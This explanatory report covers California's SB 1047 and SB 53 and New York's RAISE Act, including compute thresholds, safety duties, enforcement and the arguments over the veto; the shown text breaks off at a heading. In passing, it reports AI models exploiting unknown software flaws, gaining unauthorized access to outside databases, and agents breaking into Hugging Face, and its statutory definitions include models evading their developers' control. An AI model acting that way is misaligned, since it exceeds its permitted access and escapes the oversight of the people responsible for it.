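# SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act: how California and New York regulate frontier AI developers

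## What are the three bills, and why did states write them?

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state bills that set safety duties for the companies training the most capable AI models. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53, a narrower bill, a year later. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. All three bills address rare and very large harms, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon, and they place duties on the company that trains a model rather than on the businesses that later use it. Illinois has since passed a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with such laws.

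State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 (Senate Bill 1047) in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required a developer to adopt a written safety and security protocol before training a large model, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, traces both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act back to SB 1047.

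Wiener introduced SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in January 2025. Newsom had by then convened a group of academics to advise on how California should regulate such models, and SB 53 follows their June 2025 report. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and a report with each new model, and to tell the state about certain serious incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called this "a very light-touch approach". Three advocacy groups (Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) sponsored the bill, and the developer Anthropic supported it. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it has been in force since January 1, 2026.

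In New York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of a rewrite. She signed the rewritten version, which is close to SB 53, in March 2026. The state has spent the autumn of 2026 preparing to enforce it. In September, Hochul announced the first full-time hire for a new AI oversight office, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office, which is part of the Department of Financial Services, opened a portal on November 10 where large developers must register. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced her own enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

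### Which models and companies the laws cover

Both enacted laws apply to a "frontier model". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. "General-purpose" means that the developer trained the model on broad data and designed it for many kinds of task. The total number of operations is the model's training compute, usually written in FLOP (floating-point operations). The rewritten New York text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies this definition almost word for word.

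A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. It counts as a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. SB 1047 used a slightly different test, under which "covered models" had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at market prices for cloud computing.

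The bills use a count of training operations to decide which models to cover. Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, but a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use because it has to secure and pay for the chips. Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable. A high threshold also spares small firms, an aim California's legislature stated in its findings for SB 53.

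A common rule of thumb gives the number:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that it learns from. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. That is where the six comes from. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion training tokens:

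6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP

This model is 5 percent over the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Trained on 30 trillion tokens, it would have used 9 × 10^25 FLOP and not been covered. But both statutes count later training of the same model, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If the developer stopped at 30 trillion tokens and then used another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would again be 1.05 × 10^26. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction, so an advertised parameter count can make a model look closer to the threshold than it is.

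Compute remains a proxy for the danger that concerns lawmakers. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. California's legislature partly conceded the point a year later, when it wrote in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The first version of New York's bill tried to close part of this gap by covering some smaller models that learn from a frontier model's output, a technique called distillation. The best defense of the compute threshold is that it only determines which companies must test for danger, and leaves the tests to determine whether a given model is dangerous. A rule based on measured capability would need another way to decide who has to run the tests.

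### The harms the bills address

SB 53's central term is "catastrophic risk", and it has a size and a route. The size is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The route must be one of these:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
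- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets the damage threshold and arises through one of the listed routes. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists the threshold and the routes side by side, as if any one were enough. A model that escapes its developer's control without putting dozens of lives or a billion dollars at risk is therefore not a catastrophic risk. The law also excludes harm from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

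The earlier texts used the term "critical harm" and set different thresholds. SB 1047 set the threshold at mass casualties. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and for crimes by a model acting with little supervision, $500 million in damage also qualified. New York's first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

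Most state AI laws address issues other than frontier AI development. Colorado's SB 205, enacted in 2024, covers discrimination by automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Latham & Watkins (2025), in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, counted more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in 2025, on matters such as companion chatbots, pricing algorithms and deepfakes. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, says consumer-protection bills tend to bind "deployers", the businesses that use an AI tool on their customers, while SB 53 binds developers.

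States made this choice because of the kind of harm involved. A hiring tool that marks down older applicants does so repeatedly and leaves evidence in the employer's records, so a regulator can correct the harm afterwards. An engineered epidemic would leave no such record to learn from, and its harm could not be undone. It could also start from a model that no customer has used, which is why SB 53 covers a developer's internal use of its own models.

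In 2024 much of this was conjecture, as critics pointed out. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opened with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who named risks ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction. Part of the conjecture has since come true. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also helped write the report behind SB 53, so the paper is sympathetic to the law, but the incidents are not in dispute. They fall under the cyberattack part of the definition and did not come near 50 casualties.

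### Why the states acted

Congress had passed no comparable statute. Even when he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. When he signed SB 53, his office blamed the federal government's failure to enact "comprehensive, sensible AI policy" and offered the law as a model for the country (California Governor's Office, 2025, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*). Hochul made nearly the same argument in New York, saying in her signing statement that the two states were creating a shared benchmark "as the federal government lags behind" (quoted in Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

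California had a second reason to legislate, because the industry is based there. Newsom wrote in his veto message for SB 1047 that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and his office repeated the figure when it announced SB 53. That figure covers AI companies of every sort. For frontier models, it matters more that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters around San Francisco Bay. New York has no similar cluster of headquarters. Its law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a developer comes under it by offering a model to New Yorkers.

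The legislatures also doubted that they could rely on companies' promises. The main developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but both legislatures stated in their findings that some companies' disclosures were inconsistent or insufficient, and that the public needed mandatory, standardized ones.

Opponents thought states were the wrong level of government to regulate frontier AI. Some argued that the federal government should handle national security risks, a view Newsom rejected in his veto message. Others expected the paperwork to slow innovation, and differing state rules to slow it further. President Trump also argued against state AI laws in an executive order a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

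### How the bills moved

In California, both houses must pass a bill in identical words, so if the second house amends it, the first has to vote again. Each vote count therefore applies only to the version voted on, and these bills changed a good deal. The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in May 2024, but LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between June 5 and August 22, before the final votes. The Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 to 0, then accepted the Assembly's narrower version by 29 to 8.

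In enrollment, the next step, officials prepare the text that both houses agreed on and present it to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto. The California State Assembly's *Assembly File* (2024) includes a rule giving legislators 60 calendar days, not counting joint recesses, to take up a veto. They did not override the veto of SB 1047.

New York's process is slower and gives the governor more leeway. The legislature can wait months to deliver a bill it has passed, and the governor's time to decide starts only on delivery. Both houses passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, and Hochul received it on December 9. She then used a chapter amendment, an agreement by which the governor signs a bill and the legislature passes a second law changing it. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes her regular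 use of these agreements as a way to sign bills she might otherwise have vetoed. She objected that the RAISE Act, as passed, imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

The follow-up law repealed and replaced the entire June 2025 text, so "the RAISE Act" can mean either of two quite different documents. Even the sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), gives the old bill's number but describes the new bill's fines.

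### Timeline

The legislative dates below come mainly from public bill trackers. These include FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* for SB 1047, Plural Policy's *SB 53* and *S 6953* for the two later bills, and Digital Policy Alert for New York's rewrite.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 7, 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| May 21, 2024 | California Senate passes SB 1047, 32 to 1 |
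| August 28, 2024 | California Assembly passes the amended SB 1047 |
| August 29, 2024 | Senate approves the final text |
| September 9, 2024 | Legislature presents the enrolled bill to Newsom |
| September 29, 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| January 7, 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| March 5, 2025 | Bores introduces the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly |
| March 27, 2025 | Gounardes introduces it in the New York Senate |
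| May 28, 2025 | California Senate passes an early version of SB 53, 37 to 0 |
| June 2025 | Newsom's working group publishes its final report |
| June 12, 2025 | Both New York houses pass the RAISE Act |
| September 12, 2025 | California Assembly passes the narrowed SB 53 |
| September 13, 2025 | California Senate accepts the changes, 29 to 8 |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 11, 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws |
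| December 19, 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act, subject to a chapter amendment |
| January 1, 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| January 8, 2026 | New York's legislature takes up the chapter amendment |
| March 27, 2026 | Hochul signs the chapter amendment |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| September 21, 2026 | Hochul announces the first full-time hire for New York's AI oversight office |
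| November 10, 2026 | New York opens registration for large frontier developers |
| November 17, 2026 | New York's attorney general announces an AI enforcement unit |
| December 2026 | Last month for developers to register before the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

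## What would SB 1047 have required?

Under SB 1047, a developer's duties would have begun before it trained a model and lasted as long as it offered that model to anyone. The final text, which the California Legislature sent to Newsom in September 2024, would have let each company write its own safety plan and allowed the attorney general to sue a company whose carelessness hurt someone. Earlier drafts gave the state a larger role, with a new agency to oversee developers and perjury charges for false certifications, but Wiener removed most of that in August 2024.

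### Which models and harms the bill covered

A model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs exactly $100 million. If computing cost more than that, any run over 10^26 operations also passed the cost test. At lower prices the cost test set the threshold, so at 50 cents a developer could use twice as much compute before the bill applied, because 10^26 operations would cost only $50 million. Computing tends to get cheaper, so the amount of compute a developer could use before being covered would probably have risen over time. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency was to update the compute figure every year, but it could not change the $100 million, which would have risen only with inflation.

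The bill had a separate test for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Below that level, the original developer still had to consider the risks of modified copies, which the bill called "covered model derivatives". The final text counts a lightly fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the cheap fine-tuning that most people do. The condition looks like a drafting slip, and it was not in the June version.

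SB 1047 had no revenue test, so a startup that spent more than $100 million on one large training run would have had the same duties as Google.

In the bill's definition of "critical harm", the $500 million damage threshold applied to cyberattacks on infrastructure and to crimes by a loosely supervised model. Harm from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counted only if it caused mass casualties. The definition also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass", so courts would have had to settle the number.

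The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Wiener added the words "ordinary person" in August. Nathan Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the bill should still cover harm from a model that pieced together obscure virology papers into instructions for a bioweapon, even though the papers were public. Calvin was counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors.

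### Before training

A developer would first have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, using reasonable cybersecurity that took account of "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers.

The developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model that it controlled. This duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) stressed this point to reassure open-source developers that the models they downloaded would contain no kill switch. The limit also means that a shutdown does little good once a model's weights (its trained parameters) are public or stolen. When shutting a model down, the developer had to consider whether this would disrupt critical infrastructure.

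The main document SB 1047 would have required was a safety and security protocol describing how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm and when it would order a full shutdown. The tests had to account for what people might later do to the model, such as removing its safeguards or connecting it to new tools. The protocol also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. This requirement gave the bill much of its practical force, because nobody can prove that a company broke a promise as vague as taking safety seriously.

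SB 1047 would have required the developer to put senior staff in charge of compliance and review its safety and security protocol every year. The developer would also have had to publish the protocol, redacting it only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and show the attorney general the full text on request.

### Before use or release

After training a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and take reasonable care that people could trace the model's actions back to it.

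SB 1047 would have barred developers from using or releasing a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The bill set no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk, so a developer could have proceeded if it judged the remaining risk reasonable, though a court might later have disagreed.

These rules also covered internal use. They exempted only training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law, so a company would have had to finish its assessment before using an unreleased model for other work, such as developing its own software.

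Supporters thought these requirements were modest. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that developers already claimed to do similar risk assessments, and called the bill "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. It also denied that the bill created a licensing regime. That was a fair description of the final text, but it was strained for the June version then before the committee, which required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. That requirement comes close to a license. By July 3, the bill instead required a yearly audit, still starting in 2028.

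### Audits, statements and incident reports

The yearly audits were to start on January 1, 2026. An independent auditor would see the unredacted documents and report on whether the developer had complied, where it had fallen short, and how well its internal controls worked. The developer would have to publish the report, again with limited redactions. The Government Operations Agency had until January 1, 2027, a year after the audit requirement began, to write binding rules for auditors. The first auditors might have had only the field's "best practices" to guide them, and hardly any existed.

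A company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign a statement of compliance each year and send it to the state attorney general. The first statement would have been due within 30 days of the model's first use or release. The statement had to describe the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them even if everyone followed it.

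Developers also had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The clock started when the developer learned of the incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. The bill listed four kinds:

- a model acts on its own, other than at a user's request;
- someone steals, leaks, misuses or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or the weights "escape";
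- technical or administrative controls fail critically;
- someone uses a model without authorization to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

An event on this list counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. A chatbot that sends an email nobody asked for has acted on its own, but its developer would not have had to report it. But no harm needed to have occurred, and the bill made no exception for incidents during testing. A developer would therefore at least have had to consider whether to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face in 2026.

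### Cloud providers, employees and new public bodies

SB 1047 would also have imposed duties on companies that rent out computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would perform 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was and how it paid, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's computing resources. These checks would have helped the state find a developer that trained a covered model without telling anyone.

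The bill would have prohibited developers from preventing or punishing employees' reports to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner if the employees had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the bill's safety rules or that any AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reports about a model's risk would have been protected even if the model was too small to be a covered model and the employer had broken no law. "Employee" included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Developers would also have had to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who used it, and pass reports to uninvolved directors every quarter.

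A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the Government Operations Agency's rules and guidance before they took effect. The governor would have appointed five members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four, including two academics. No member could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which would have made the industry seat hard to fill.

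The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public cloud computing service meant to give researchers and startups access to computing power. A 14-member consortium was to plan it, preferably within the University of California, and report by January 1, 2026. All of this would have happened only if the legislature funded it in a budget.

### When the attorney general could sue

Only the attorney general could go to court under the bill, apart from employees seeking protection against retaliation. The attorney general could seek an injunction over any violation, but could seek large fines only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. This threshold was far lower than critical harm, since an injury to one person would meet it. A developer that failed to publish its protocol without causing such harm or threat could face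 a court order but not these fines.

The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones:

| Cost of training compute | First violation, up to | Later violations, up to |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million |

The bill tied developers' fines to compute, so they would have grown with the models. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages. Cloud operators would have faced smaller fines, starting at $50,000 and capped at $10 million for related violations. Developers could not have used contracts to shift their liability to customers, and a court could have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability.

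Much would have depended on whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". Courts would have had to consider the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, how it compared with those of rivals with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. Because of the comparison with rivals, one careful company would have raised the standard for the rest, but if every company were lax, each could have defended itself by citing the others' practices.

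### How the bill changed from February to August 2024

BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) lists ten amended versions between the bill's introduction and its final passage. The early versions were much stricter than the final one. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analyzed the March 20 version, which had no cost test. That version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any other model that could be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks.

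In that version, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as giving significant help with a biological weapon. The developer certified its answer under penalty of perjury. If it could not make the determination, it had to adopt a protocol, a shutdown capability and other safeguards, and it could not start training if an unreasonable risk remained. The final bill restricted only use and release.

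Under the early plan, developers would have had to predict what a model could do before it existed, but amendments removed this requirement in stages. Wiener first renamed this determination a "limited duty exemption". The June 5 version then lowered the test for the exemption. A developer no longer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability and needed only to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had none, according to the bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). Two weeks later the Assembly privacy committee removed the exemption, so every covered model would have needed a protocol. By then the bill also had its $100 million cost test.

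Earlier versions of SB 1047 would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to receive developers' certifications, issue safety standards, accredit auditors and advise the attorney general on violations. The June amendments moved it from the Department of Technology to the Government Operations Agency and put it under a five-member board.

Wiener's August amendments removed the Division from the bill and gave three of its jobs to the Government Operations Agency: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. They also removed liability for perjury, although Calvin noted that existing law on filing false documents with a public agency still applied.

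They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Reasonable assurance meant that a developer had to be able to vouch that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk. A developer meets the standard of reasonable care, which is the usual one in negligence law, by doing what a reasonable person would have done in its place, even if something still goes wrong.

Two of the August changes made the bill tougher. Audits would begin in 2026 instead of 2028, and developers would have to publish their protocols and audit reports rather than only file them with the Division.

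### What Anthropic asked for

Many of the August changes followed a letter that Anthropic (2024) sent to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on July 23. The company said it would support the bill only if the legislature made a long list of changes. It accepted that developers should have to publish safety plans and be honest about them. It mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, under which the state could punish a company for an inadequate plan before anything had gone wrong.

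Anthropic argued in its letter that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. The company had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. A state agency with no experience of building such models might require the wrong things. Anthropic thought it would be better to let companies choose their own precautions and hold them liable if a poor choice led to a catastrophe. Courts do not blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the maker could not have prevented it, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help.

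The weakness of this approach is that it relies on fear of a lawsuit to prevent harm that a lawsuit cannot repair. A company might be unable to pay for a disaster with mass casualties, and one that thinks such a disaster impossible will not spend money to avoid it. Anthropic saw the second problem as an advantage because skeptics could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril", although most of the harm would fall on other people.

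The final text met some of the requests in full, some in part and others not at all:

| Request in the July letter | Final text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Done, but the Board stayed and another agency took over some powers |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly: large fines required harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions were available for any violation |
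| Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging reasonable care | Done |
| Remove references to perjury | Done |
| Drop the rule that developers and cloud providers charge uniform, published prices | Done |
| Publish a redacted safety plan instead of filing it with the Division | Done |
| Stop naming deletion of a model's weights as a remedy, and require secure storage instead | Partly: the bill no longer mentioned deletion, but did not add secure storage |
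| Treat fine-tuning as a new model only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly: the bill adopted the $10 million figure only |
| Ask for less precise and repeatable test procedures | Partly: developers no longer had to specify tests before training, but still had to record them in repeatable detail before release |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Refused: 72 hours stayed |
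| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Refused |
| Narrow whistleblower protection and leave out contractors | Mostly refused: contractors' staff stayed protected, but could use the developer's internal channel |
| Remove the catch-all from "critical harm" | Refused |

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the bill was now "halfway" between its own proposal and the original bill. It thought the benefits likely outweighed the costs, but was not certain. Besides the requests that Wiener had refused, it worried about how the Government Operations Agency's remaining powers might combine. The agency's guidance on safety plans would not be binding, but its rules for auditors would be, and auditors would have to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. An auditor might well treat the guidance as the test of reasonable care and give a bad report to a company that departed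 from it. The company could reject the auditor's recommendations but would have to publish the report.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it said that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued SB 1047. That description fits the March version of the bill better than the final one. The final bill required a shutdown capability and records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated, but it let developers choose their own tests and safeguards. Anthropic's letter to Newsom had described the required plans as flexible.

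### The votes

In the spring, three Senate committees approved the bill with no votes against, and only one senator opposed it on the floor. It met more opposition in the Assembly, where the privacy committee approved it by 8 to 0, the judiciary committee by 9 to 1 and the appropriations committee by 11 to 3. The full Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the amended text by 30 to 9 the next day. These tallies come from the bill history that BillSponsor reproduces. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced different totals for the last two votes, 49 to 15 in the Assembly (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and 29 to 9 in the Senate (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

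Senate opposition had grown from one vote to nine while the bill became milder. In its August letter, Anthropic attributed part of the opposition to the bill's backers paying too little attention to needless burdens "until very late in the process". The bill had been before the legislature for six months by the time Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division, and Newsom had until the end of September to decide whether to sign it.

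## Why was SB 1047 vetoed, and do the reasons hold up?

SB 1047 had divided AI researchers, the industry and Newsom's own party by the time he vetoed it. His three main objections were that the bill treated a model's size as a measure of its danger, ignored how people would use the model, and went further than the evidence supported. The third was the most serious in 2024. The first two are hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later.

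### The case for the bill

In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (August 2024), four professors urged Newsom and the legislature's leaders to support the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Lawrence Lessig teaches law at Harvard, and Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley. The four stressed how much the bill left to developers, who would assess their own risks, would need no government permission to release a model, and would not face strict liability (liability without fault).

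The professors also answered investors who called the risks science fiction. They argued that if the investors were right, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing those risks. This overlooks that a company would pay for tests, audits and lawyers whether or not the danger was real. But the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and compliance would probably have cost little by comparison.

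At least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a statement supporting the bill in September. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Their view carries some weight because some of them worked at the companies that would have had to run these tests, which opponents said nobody yet knew how to do.

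Both sides also appealed to public opinion, and their polls disagreed. The bill's sponsors said 77 percent of California voters supported it, and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, ran three polls of Californians. Polls that campaigners commission on such a technical bill are weak evidence of what voters want, because few respondents have probably read the bill and their answers probably depend on the pollster's summary. People are more likely to support it when asked about safety tests for powerful AI than when asked about fines and a new state board.

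### The case against it

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator also opposed it. So did the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, as Fortune (2024) reported.

OpenAI (2024) mainly objected to a state doing the regulating. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with biological and nuclear risks. He argued that the country would be worse protected if states competed for the same few specialists, and predicted that engineers would leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will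 slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to giving the attorney general and a new state board authority over biological and nuclear risks but did not dispute the safety duties themselves.

Kwon argued for federal regulation instead of a state law, citing President Biden's executive order on AI and several bills in Congress. President Trump later rescinded the order, and the United States still has no comprehensive AI statute.

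Opposition from fellow Democrats made it politically easier for Newsom to veto the bill. On August 15, 2024, before the Assembly voted, eight California Democrats in the US House asked him to veto it if it passed. They were Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Fortune (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

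Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, argued in a letter to Wiener that the science could not yet support the bill (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Developers had no standardized tests to confirm that a model could cause a critical harm, so the bill would have held them to guidance that did not exist. She also thought the bill neglected harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and fake sexual images.

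Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that about 30 other AI bills were still moving through the legislature, and that many of them dealt with those harms. On testing, he cited draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and added that a legislature that waited for settled standards would never pass anything. His first answer resolves the complaint about neglected harms. His answer on testing is weaker, because a developer could have followed the draft guidance carefully without learning whether its model was dangerous.

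The August amendments did not change Lofgren's mind. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Assembly speaker that it would be better to control the physical tools a person needs to make a biological or chemical weapon. Such controls would work whichever AI model the person used, but they would not protect against cyberattacks, which don't require those tools.

Some of the business lobbying misdescribed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom in September that developers would face liability "regardless of culpability". By then, liability under the bill depended on whether a developer had taken reasonable care, which is a test of fault.

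### Open models and other people's misuse

The longest-running dispute was over open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify. The best-known critic on this point, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, warned in a *Fortune* op-ed that a "kill switch" requirement would damage open-source development (Li, 2024). Lofgren made the same argument, writing that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model its developer could turn off at any time. But the duty to shut a model down covered only copies the developer controlled, as Wiener and the AI researcher Gary Marcus pointed out.

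Their objection about liability was better. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, feared that a developer who had tested a model properly could still be liable if someone else modified it and caused harm. In an interview for Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), he compared this to banning raw materials because someone might make something dangerous from them. The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that developers cannot track what other people do to code they have released (Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*). Lofgren said this would matter even to small companies that the bill did not cover, because they build on models that large companies give away and would lose access if Meta decided that publishing its weights was too risky.

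Surman overstated the liability, since a developer that had taken reasonable care would have had a defense. But the bill required developers to consider how others might alter a model, and anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away. If tests had shown that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer could hardly have published the weights and still claimed to have taken reasonable care. So the bill would in effect have stopped the open release of any model with such abilities. Supporters wanted that result because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

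The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about how soon open models would become that dangerous. Lofgren cited a July 2024 report by a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them yet. If the agency was right, developers could have kept releasing models of that generation after testing them, and the restriction would have begun to block releases as models improved.

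Wiener tried to meet these concerns. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) cites the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and the provisions limited to models "controlled by the developer". The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open-source AI, still asked for a veto. Lofgren and Eshoo also saw a gap that no amendment could close, since Californians could still download weights published elsewhere. The bill would have covered developers based anywhere, but only if they did business in California.

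### What Newsom wrote

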